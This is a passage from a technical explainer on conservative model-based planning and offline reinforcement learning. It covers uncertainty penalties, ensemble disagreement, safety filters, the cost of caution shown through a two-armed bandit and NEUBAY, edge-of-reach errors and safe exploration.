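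The filter's performance depended heavily on the size and shape of the set. On a simulated vehicle whose position was subject to random pushes, the filter wrongly rejected 2% of safe states. This rose to 73% when ε was doubled and 76% when the familiarity condition was removed. Halving ε increased the share of unsafe states it missed from 7% to 27%. In the block task, the filter without the familiarity condition never succeeded, because the adversary could always choose an outcome in which the block fell in a physically impossible way.

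### A smaller gap between imagined and simulated reward

In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (September 2026), Zymla, Thiele and Pitz examined how the weight λ of a MOPO-style penalty affects a legged robot. They trained a world model for the four-legged robot ANYmal-D on about 6 million recorded transitions. The penalty was based on disagreement among the model's five output networks, which shared a core. They trained walking policies inside the model with several values of λ and compared the reward that the model predicted with the reward in a physics simulator.

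Without a penalty, the policy earned a higher imagined reward but visited states with more disagreement. A stronger penalty reduced the disagreement, the imagined reward, and the gap between imagined and simulated reward. Zymla and colleagues note that this matches what Li, Krause and Hutter found.

A smaller gap shows that the planner's reward estimates became more realistic, but not that the policy improved, since the gap also shrinks when the imagined reward falls and the simulated reward stays the same. In the machine example, a fixed radius of 9 closes the gap but leaves the planner at the worst setting. A designer who tunes λ should therefore look at the simulated reward itself, or at the real reward if testing the robot is safe.

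### How an optimizer finds underestimated unfamiliarity

A planner that penalizes unfamiliarity favors actions that the ensemble wrongly rates as familiar, as well as actions whose cost the model underestimates.

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 candidate actions, and each action's radius has a 95% probability of being valid, meaning that the action's robust cost is at least its true cost. About 50 actions should then have a robust cost below their true cost. If all 1,000 actions have the same true cost, the planner will pick one of these 50, because each has a lower robust cost than every action with a valid radius.

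Having a familiar action with a lower true cost only partly protects the planner from choosing a worse one. Suppose the 1,000 actions each have a true cost of 10, and their predicted costs have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation 1. The planner adds a margin of 1.645 to each prediction, which covers the error in any one prediction 95% of the time. If it also has a familiar action with a true cost of 8 and a robust cost of 8.5, it still picks one of the 1,000 worse actions 56% of the time.

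The *union bound* gives a safe confidence level for each radius. The probability that at least one radius fails is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities, even if the errors are related. To keep the total at or below 5%, each of the 1,000 radii may fail with probability at most 5% / 1,000 = 0.005%, which means a confidence level of 99.995%. If the errors really are normal, this stricter level has little downside. The margin grows from 1.645 to 3.89, and the planner picks an expensive action less than 0.01% of the time.

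It is hard to confirm that a radius reaches 99.995%. Conformal calibration needs at least 19,999 cases to give a finite radius at that level, and UNISafe's largest calibration set had 500 runs. The number of candidate plans also grows quickly with plan length. A vehicle with three steering options at each step has 59,049 possible ten-step plans. Many of these plans have similar errors, so the union bound is stricter than necessary, but nobody knows by how much.

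Small ensembles add a further problem because their members sometimes agree by chance. Suppose the networks' errors in one predicted quantity are independent and normal. The measured standard deviation is then less than a quarter of the true one for about 0.7% of actions with five networks, but only about 0.005% with ten. A larger ensemble therefore makes chance agreement much rarer, but it does not correct errors that all its members share.

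#### Measurements

Estimates of unfamiliarity predict model error well on data that no optimizer has selected. Hansen and Wang tested three signals on 9,000 held-out sequences from the 200 simulated tasks on which they had trained their model. Each signal had a rank correlation with prediction quality of about 0.80 in absolute value. For normally distributed quantities, a correlation of 0.80 leaves about 60% of the error's standard deviation unexplained. Among thousands of states with a low signal, some will have large errors, and a planner that searches for low predicted costs will tend to find those states.

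The evidence is less encouraging when a policy is optimized to avoid disagreement. Seo and colleagues trained a policy for the block-pulling task with LOMPO, a version of MOPO for camera images, and penalized disagreement. The policy failed in 63% of runs, and in 95% when the blocks' size, weight and friction varied. Adding the UNISafe filter reduced these rates to 26% and 36%. In the easier setting, the filter also lowered the world model's average error along the policy's trajectories from 79.1 to 54.3. This means that, despite the penalty, the unfiltered policy was still entering states where the model was inaccurate.

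The penalty may have been too weak, which would partly explain the result. The divergence among five networks is at most ln 5, and the weight was 0.5, so the penalty could not exceed about 0.8 per step. If the policy learned from the same rewards as the main task policy, success was worth 10 points. The comparison therefore favors a hard threshold over this particular penalty, but it doesn't show how a stronger penalty would perform.

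Seo and Bajcsy measured exploitation more directly by having their adversary search for the most favorable future instead of the least favorable one, then comparing the result with a vehicle that had no disturbances. The filter missed 6% of unsafe states with the familiarity condition and 32% without it, because the search without the condition found impossible escapes from danger. But Seo and Bajcsy caution that their coverage guarantee may weaken as the adversary steers predictions away from the calibration data. Thind and colleagues measured the same effect for optimized decisions at chemical plants.

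### Errors that no threshold catches

A stricter threshold helps only if dangerous actions have higher estimated unfamiliarity than safe ones, and they don't when the networks agree on a wrong prediction. Suppose the five networks in the machine example all learn the straight line that fits the record exactly. They all predict a cost of 1 at x = 4, where the true cost is 10, and their disagreement is zero, just as it is at x = 1. No weight or threshold can separate the two settings. Networks with the same design, trained on the same record, are likely to share such errors, and networks with a shared core, like those of the legged robot, are even more likely to. A radius that grows with distance would still separate the settings, but it needs a smoothness constant.

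Disagreement also doesn't reflect anything the model does not represent. If an encoder maps two situations to the same latent state, every estimate computed from that state gives both the same unfamiliarity. For example, a model that receives only a machine's speed and temperature makes the same predictions for a new bearing and a worn one. Disagreement stays low until wear affects one of those measurements.

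When Hansen and Wang gave their model an image of a maze it had never seen, it reproduced the player and the goal in the right places but drew the walls of a maze from its training data. Every plan that starts from such a latent state uses the wrong walls. On ten unseen tasks, the reconstructed images were about 21 decibels worse than on familiar ones, which corresponds to a squared error more than 100 times as large. Comparing the reconstruction with the camera image can reveal such errors in the present state, but not in predicted states, which have no camera image.

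Hansen and Wang used 50 runs of random actions per new task to retrain the part of the model that predicts the next state, but the predicted videos remained much worse than repeating the last frame. When they also retrained the encoder and decoder on the same data, the predictions became better than repeating the frame. Encoders that others had trained on much larger image collections reproduced familiar and unseen tasks about equally well without retraining. A broad encoder is therefore a promising remedy for missing visual features, but it can't supply a quantity that the cameras don't show, such as the friction of a spatula.

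Seo and Bajcsy acknowledge that their adversary also cannot recover outcomes that the model has never learned to represent. It could simulate the egg slipping because the training data included slippery spatulas.

### Using the estimate to collect data

A planner that can still experiment can use unfamiliarity to decide what to try next. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reverses the sign of MOPO's penalty, so that the robot favors plans with more disagreement while it is learning. Hansen and Wang used one of their signals in the same way. They collected 50 runs for each of the unseen tasks, choosing the plans with the highest predicted error, and retrained the model. On a scale from 0 to 1, this raised the score for planning with the model from 0.276 to 0.325. Retraining on random actions gave 0.228, and retraining on data from experts or human players gave 0.362. Each task had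 only three test episodes, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

A planner with only offline data has fewer options. It can reweight that data. Hansen and Wang did this by sampling every task equally instead of every frame, which improved the predicted videos by a modest 0.88 decibels. *MEND* (2026) locates suspicious parts of a predicted latent state and moves them toward states that are valid under the model, or saves them for later retraining. The correction may repair a garbled prediction, but if an action really does lead somewhere new, moving the prediction toward familiar states could make the action look safer than it is.

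Collecting data where disagreement is high corrects the model there, but it gives the robot no reason to visit places where all the networks make the same error. The robot will discover that error only if its planner sends it there for another reason, and it can learn from the error only if its first mistake does not cause too much harm.

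## What caution costs

A planner that widens its ambiguity set for unfamiliar actions avoids them because it has little data on them. While it avoids them, it collects no more. If one of these actions is better than current practice, the planner can miss the gain for as long as it operates. Its bounds remain valid, so its owners get no warning of the loss.

Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this drawback of caution matters most when a policy will keep learning during use, as many robots and language models now do. Cautious training gives untried actions a probability near zero. Later training often just shifts probability among actions the policy already takes, so it may never find better untried actions. A planner that recomputes its ambiguity sets as the record grows can recover more easily, but someone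 else has to supply the new data.

### The untried arm

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a *two-armed bandit*, a game in which a player pulls one of two levers, called arms, on each turn. Arm 0 gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. The record contains 1,000 pulls of arm 0 and none of arm 1. The predictions of networks trained on this record differ about ten times as much for arm 1 as for arm 0, so a planner that penalizes this disagreement heavily enough always pulls arm 0.

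In the tests, planners played games of 100 pulls in which arm 1 had a payout probability between 1% and 99%. A planner without a penalty tried arm 1 briefly and then stayed with the better arm. It earned slightly less than the cautious planner when arm 1 was worse, and clearly more when arm 1 was better.

A simple rule gives a sense of the amounts at stake. The player pulls arm 1 ten times, stays with it for the other 90 pulls if it has paid at least six times, and otherwise returns to arm 0. The average earnings are:

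| Arm 1 pays | Always arm 0 | Ten trials first | Better arm throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of the time | 50 | 45 | 50 |
| 30% | 50 | 47.1 | 50 |
| 70% | 50 | 67.3 | 70 |
| 100% | 50 | 100 | 100 |

If all payout probabilities for arm 1 are equally likely, the rule earns 60.2 on average. The gain of 10.2 over always pulling arm 0 is the *value of information* from the trials. It depends on how often the player can use the results. A player with only one pull gains nothing from learning how it turned out, so this argument against caution is strong only when the choice recurs.

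A worst-case planner skips the trials even if it knows that arm 1's payout probability never changes. The worst possible probability is 0, at which each pull of arm 1 loses 0.5 on average. A planner that minimized its largest average shortfall from the better arm would choose the trials, because that shortfall is 5 with the trials and 50 with always pulling arm 0.

### Averaging over plausible models

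The Bayesian alternative replaces the worst case with an average. The planner considers many models that fit the record, gives each a probability, and solves

min over policies of Σ_m (probability of model m) × (expected cost of the policy if m is true).

The true model is unknown but fixed throughout a run, so earlier outcomes are evidence about it, and the best policy depends on the history as well as the current state. In the bandit, a player who has won eight of ten pulls on arm 1 should act differently from one who has won two.

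This average can be lower than the true cost, unlike the worst case over an ambiguity set that contains the truth. It also depends on the probabilities assigned to the models. If the models are an ensemble of networks, the prior for arm 1 depends partly on their random starting weights.

Ni and colleagues apply the idea to simulated robots with a method named NEUBAY. It trains 128 networks on the record and keeps the 100 that predict held-out data best. Each imagined run uses one of these networks throughout, and a policy with memory learns to do well with any of them. A run ends at the task's time limit or when the networks' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the record. Many runs last hundreds of steps, whereas most such methods stop after 1 to 20.

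They compared NEUBAY with other methods on 33 datasets. A score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to an expert policy.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (simulated walking and running) | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| D4RL Adroit (a robot arm handling objects) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| D4RL AntMaze (a legged robot in a maze) | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

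(For Adroit, the baseline is the best method with a world model. ReBRAC, which has none, averaged 35.2.)

The best cautious method beats NEUBAY on all four averages, although NEUBAY clearly beats MOPO (70.3) and RAMBO (68.9) on D4RL locomotion. NEUBAY set a new best mean on 7 of the 33 datasets, and three of these gains were statistically significant.

The pattern across datasets partly matches the bandit example. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets with low-quality behavior and on 5 of 7 with medium-quality behavior and moderately broad coverage. It was among the best on only 3 of 15 with medium-quality behavior and narrow coverage. A log of one fairly competent operator would belong to this last group, where caution still works better.

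"Among the best" means not significantly below the highest mean, so methods with more variable results qualify more easily. On hopper-random, one of the five low-quality datasets, NEUBAY averaged 24.5 with a standard deviation of 28.5, while the best method averaged 33.4.

### Adding a penalty to the same method

Methods differ in many ways besides caution, so to isolate its effect, Ni and colleagues added a MOPO-style penalty to NEUBAY. With a weight of 1, the penalty subtracts 1 from the reward of an imagined step with average disagreement.

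| Benchmark | No penalty | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Adroit, 3 datasets | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| AntMaze, 4 datasets | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

(The last two rows leave out datasets on which NEUBAY scored near zero.)

Heavy penalties lowered scores on average. On halfcheetah-random, a record of random movements, the heaviest penalty cut the score from 37.0 to 1.2. But on hopper-medium, a narrow record of one mediocre policy, a penalty weight of 0.2 raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, and on hopper-random, a weight of 0.04 raised the score from 24.5 to 48.2.

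Choosing the best of the five weights for each D4RL locomotion dataset would give an average of 86.8, above every method in the comparison. This figure is too optimistic because of the optimizer's curse, but it suggests that much of the performance lost to caution comes from using the same amount of it on every dataset. The test also slightly favors no penalty, since Ni and colleagues tuned the other settings without one.

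### What average scores leave out

NEUBAY uses no penalties, but it ends each simulated trajectory when the networks disagree too much. Where MOReL would penalize the policy for reaching that point, NEUBAY adds an estimate of the reward still to come.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, also drop the uncertainty penalty and draw models at random according to their plausibility. But they subtract a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and a reference policy. This divergence is infinite if the policy takes an action that the reference never takes, so with a reference policy that always pulls arm 0, their planner could never try arm 1.

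NEUBAY's results also rely on access to the real task. For each dataset, Ni and colleagues chose two settings by trying up to 15 combinations and testing the resulting policies in the real environment. The comparison with other methods is reasonable because those methods are commonly tuned the same way, but this tuning isn't possible with only offline data. On a real machine, trying a bad combination would mean running a bad policy. Ni and colleagues suggest using the learned models to choose the settings instead.

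The most serious objection concerns harm. Suppose arm 1 gives a reward 90% of the time, but each pull has a 1% chance of breaking the machine for good. Always pulling arm 1 scores about 57 on average, compared with 50 for arm 0, but has a 63% chance of breaking the machine. This policy would still rank first in a table of average scores. Learning from mistakes doesn't help once the machine is broken, whereas a simulated robot that falls over can start again. Ni and colleagues recommend NEUBAY for settings that permit adaptation during use, and they accept that penalties can be added back where safety is critical.

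In theory, a cautious planner need not do worse than current practice. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an idealized agent that learns with a mentor's help and judges its options pessimistically. The agent performs at least as well as the mentor, and its designers can choose how high to set the probability that it never causes an unprecedented event of a given class. The paper gives no tractable algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind. Matching the mentor is also a modest goal if the mentor has never tried arm 1.

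### Errors where imagined runs stop

Some of the evidence that penalties correct model errors may reflect a different problem. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the learned world model with the exact simulator and changed nothing else. An exact model has no errors, so penalties on model uncertainty are zero. If model error were the only problem, performance should have improved or stayed the same. Instead it collapsed on most datasets:

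| Dataset | Learned model, with penalty | Exact model, penalty zero | Exact model, RAVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |
| Halfcheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 77.3 |

(The penalty method is MOBILE. RAVL is Sims and colleagues' own method.)

The failure comes from the way these methods estimate the value of a state, meaning the total reward they expect from there on:

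1. Imagined runs start from recorded states and stop after a fixed number of steps, k, to keep model errors from accumulating.
2. Training updates the value of each state using the estimated value of the next one.
3. Some states, called *edge-of-reach* states, can appear only at step k. Training uses their estimated values but never corrects them, because no imagined run continues from there.
4. If one of these estimates is too high, the policy heads for that state, and the error spreads backward to other states.

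In a toy task with an exact model, a point moved around a plane for 30 steps, but imagined runs stopped after 10 steps. The policy ignored the reward and headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. Correcting the values of edge-of-reach states, which made up only 0.4% of the states in training, solved the problem. On the benchmark, value estimates exploded even though the imagined rewards stayed below 10 and were no higher than the true ones, so an overoptimistic model of rewards can't explain the explosion.

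Penalties on disagreement hide the edge-of-reach problem because disagreement and edge-of-reach states are both more common far from the record. RAVL addresses the problem directly by training several value estimates and using the lowest. With learned models, RAVL performs about as well as the best penalty methods.

A high benchmark score for a penalty method is therefore weak evidence that the penalty corrects model error. RAVL is also pessimistic, but about values instead of predictions, so the result doesn't show that planners can do without caution. Sims and colleagues add that the learned models for these benchmarks are very accurate, and that model error is a separate problem and may matter more elsewhere. Robust value iteration on a complete list of states avoids the edge-of-reach problem because it updates every state in every round.

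Longer imagined runs also help because discounting shrinks the effect of errors in the value estimate at the final state. With a discount factor of 0.99, an overestimate of 40 there becomes an error of 38 at the starting state after 5 steps, but only 3 after 256. This explains why NEUBAY needs long runs. When Ni and colleagues made the seemingly cautious choice to lower the disagreement cutoff so far that runs typically stopped within about ten steps, the value estimates became far too optimistic and the average score on D4RL locomotion fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

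### Collecting information safely

A planner that can still experiment can shrink its ambiguity sets by trying actions just beyond the record. In the machine example, where the widening radius keeps the planner at x = 1, the true cost at x = 1 is 4 and the robust cost at x = 1.2 is 4.9. A hundred trial runs at x = 1.2 would therefore cost, on average, at most 90 more than staying at x = 1. The planner can go back if costs rise, or take another small step if they fall. If they kept falling all the way to x = 4, it would eventually save 3 per run.

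Such trials are safe only if outcomes can't change too abruptly. Suppose a machine runs at 90 degrees and must stay below 100, and engineers know that the temperature changes by at most 3 degrees per unit of speed. Increasing the speed by 10 units could take the machine to 120 degrees, but an increase of 3 units takes it to 99 at most. If the temperature is then 96 degrees, the next increase can be at most 1.3 units.

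Limiting the average error does not by itself make small steps safer than one large jump. In the earlier temperature example, one jump to a distance of 10 had a 21% bound on the probability of overheating. Five steps of 2 have a bound of 5% each, so their combined probability could be as high as 25%, and repeat runs at each stop would add to the risk. With only that limit, small steps help only if warning signs appear before the harm and the planner stops in time.

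A planner can get some information just by looking. *EpicWorldModel* (Feng, Ost and colleagues, 2026) rewards plans whose predicted futures vary widely, rather than penalizing them. This can help, for example, when a robot has to find a fridge outside its field of view. On tasks with hidden goals, the planner's success rate was up to 22% higher than that of LeWorldModel, which predicts a single future. Rewarding such plans is safe as long as looking is harmless. But the bonus can be as large for an open stairwell as for a closed cupboard, so the robot needs a separate limit on harm.

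Organizations that make one choice per user can randomize a small share of their choices. Jiang and Xie describe this as common in industrial systems, because it makes the records useful for evaluating other policies. If a company picks at random among ten options for 1% of its users, 100,000 users yield about 100 outcomes per option. Jiang and Xie also warn that trial and error on patients, users or students can have serious consequences. Randomizing is therefore acceptable only if the worst option is tolerable for the person who gets it and harm shows up soon enough to stop the trial. Randomizing also provides little data on sequences of choices. With ten options and a 1% rate at each step, only one user in a billion would randomly get a particular series of three options.

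### Between the average and the worst case

Planners that can't experiment can still choose how much weight to give the worst case. A simple score is

(1 − w) × average cost over plausible models + w × worst cost.

Suppose a familiar action has a loss of 4, and an untried one has a loss of 3 on average but 10 under the worst model. The planner tries the new action if w, the weight on the worst-case loss, is below 1/7.

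A smoother version lets nature choose any distribution but charges it a price α for departing from the nominal one. Ni and colleagues use this idea, which they take from work on soft robustness, to explain why methods penalize disagreement. For a list of equally plausible models with expected costs C_m, it gives

score = α × ln( average of exp(C_m / α) ),

which for large α is close to the average cost plus the variance of the C_m divided by 2α. For a familiar action, the models agree and the score is just the average. If 99 models predict a cost of 0 and one predicts 100, the score is 1.7 for α = 100, 54 for α = 10 and 95 for α = 1.

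Someone has to choose w or α, and benchmark averages are a poor guide when the possible harm is much worse than a low benchmark score. With w below 1 or α above 0, the score given to an action can be lower than its true cost, even if one of the models is exactly right. No choice of w or α protects against a danger that is missing from every model on the list.

Where harm can't be undone, a safer compromise is to minimize average cost subject to a robust chance constraint on harm. In the bandit, the planner could then try arm 1 even if plausible models predicted very different payouts, as long as the arm's probability of breaking the machine was low enough under every one of them.

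This requires coverage and a limit on the total risk of all trials. Because worst-case bounds on harm are often loose, a strict limit may rule out every trial. Engineers would then have to make the trials less dangerous, for example with a cutoff switch that works even if the world model is wrong.
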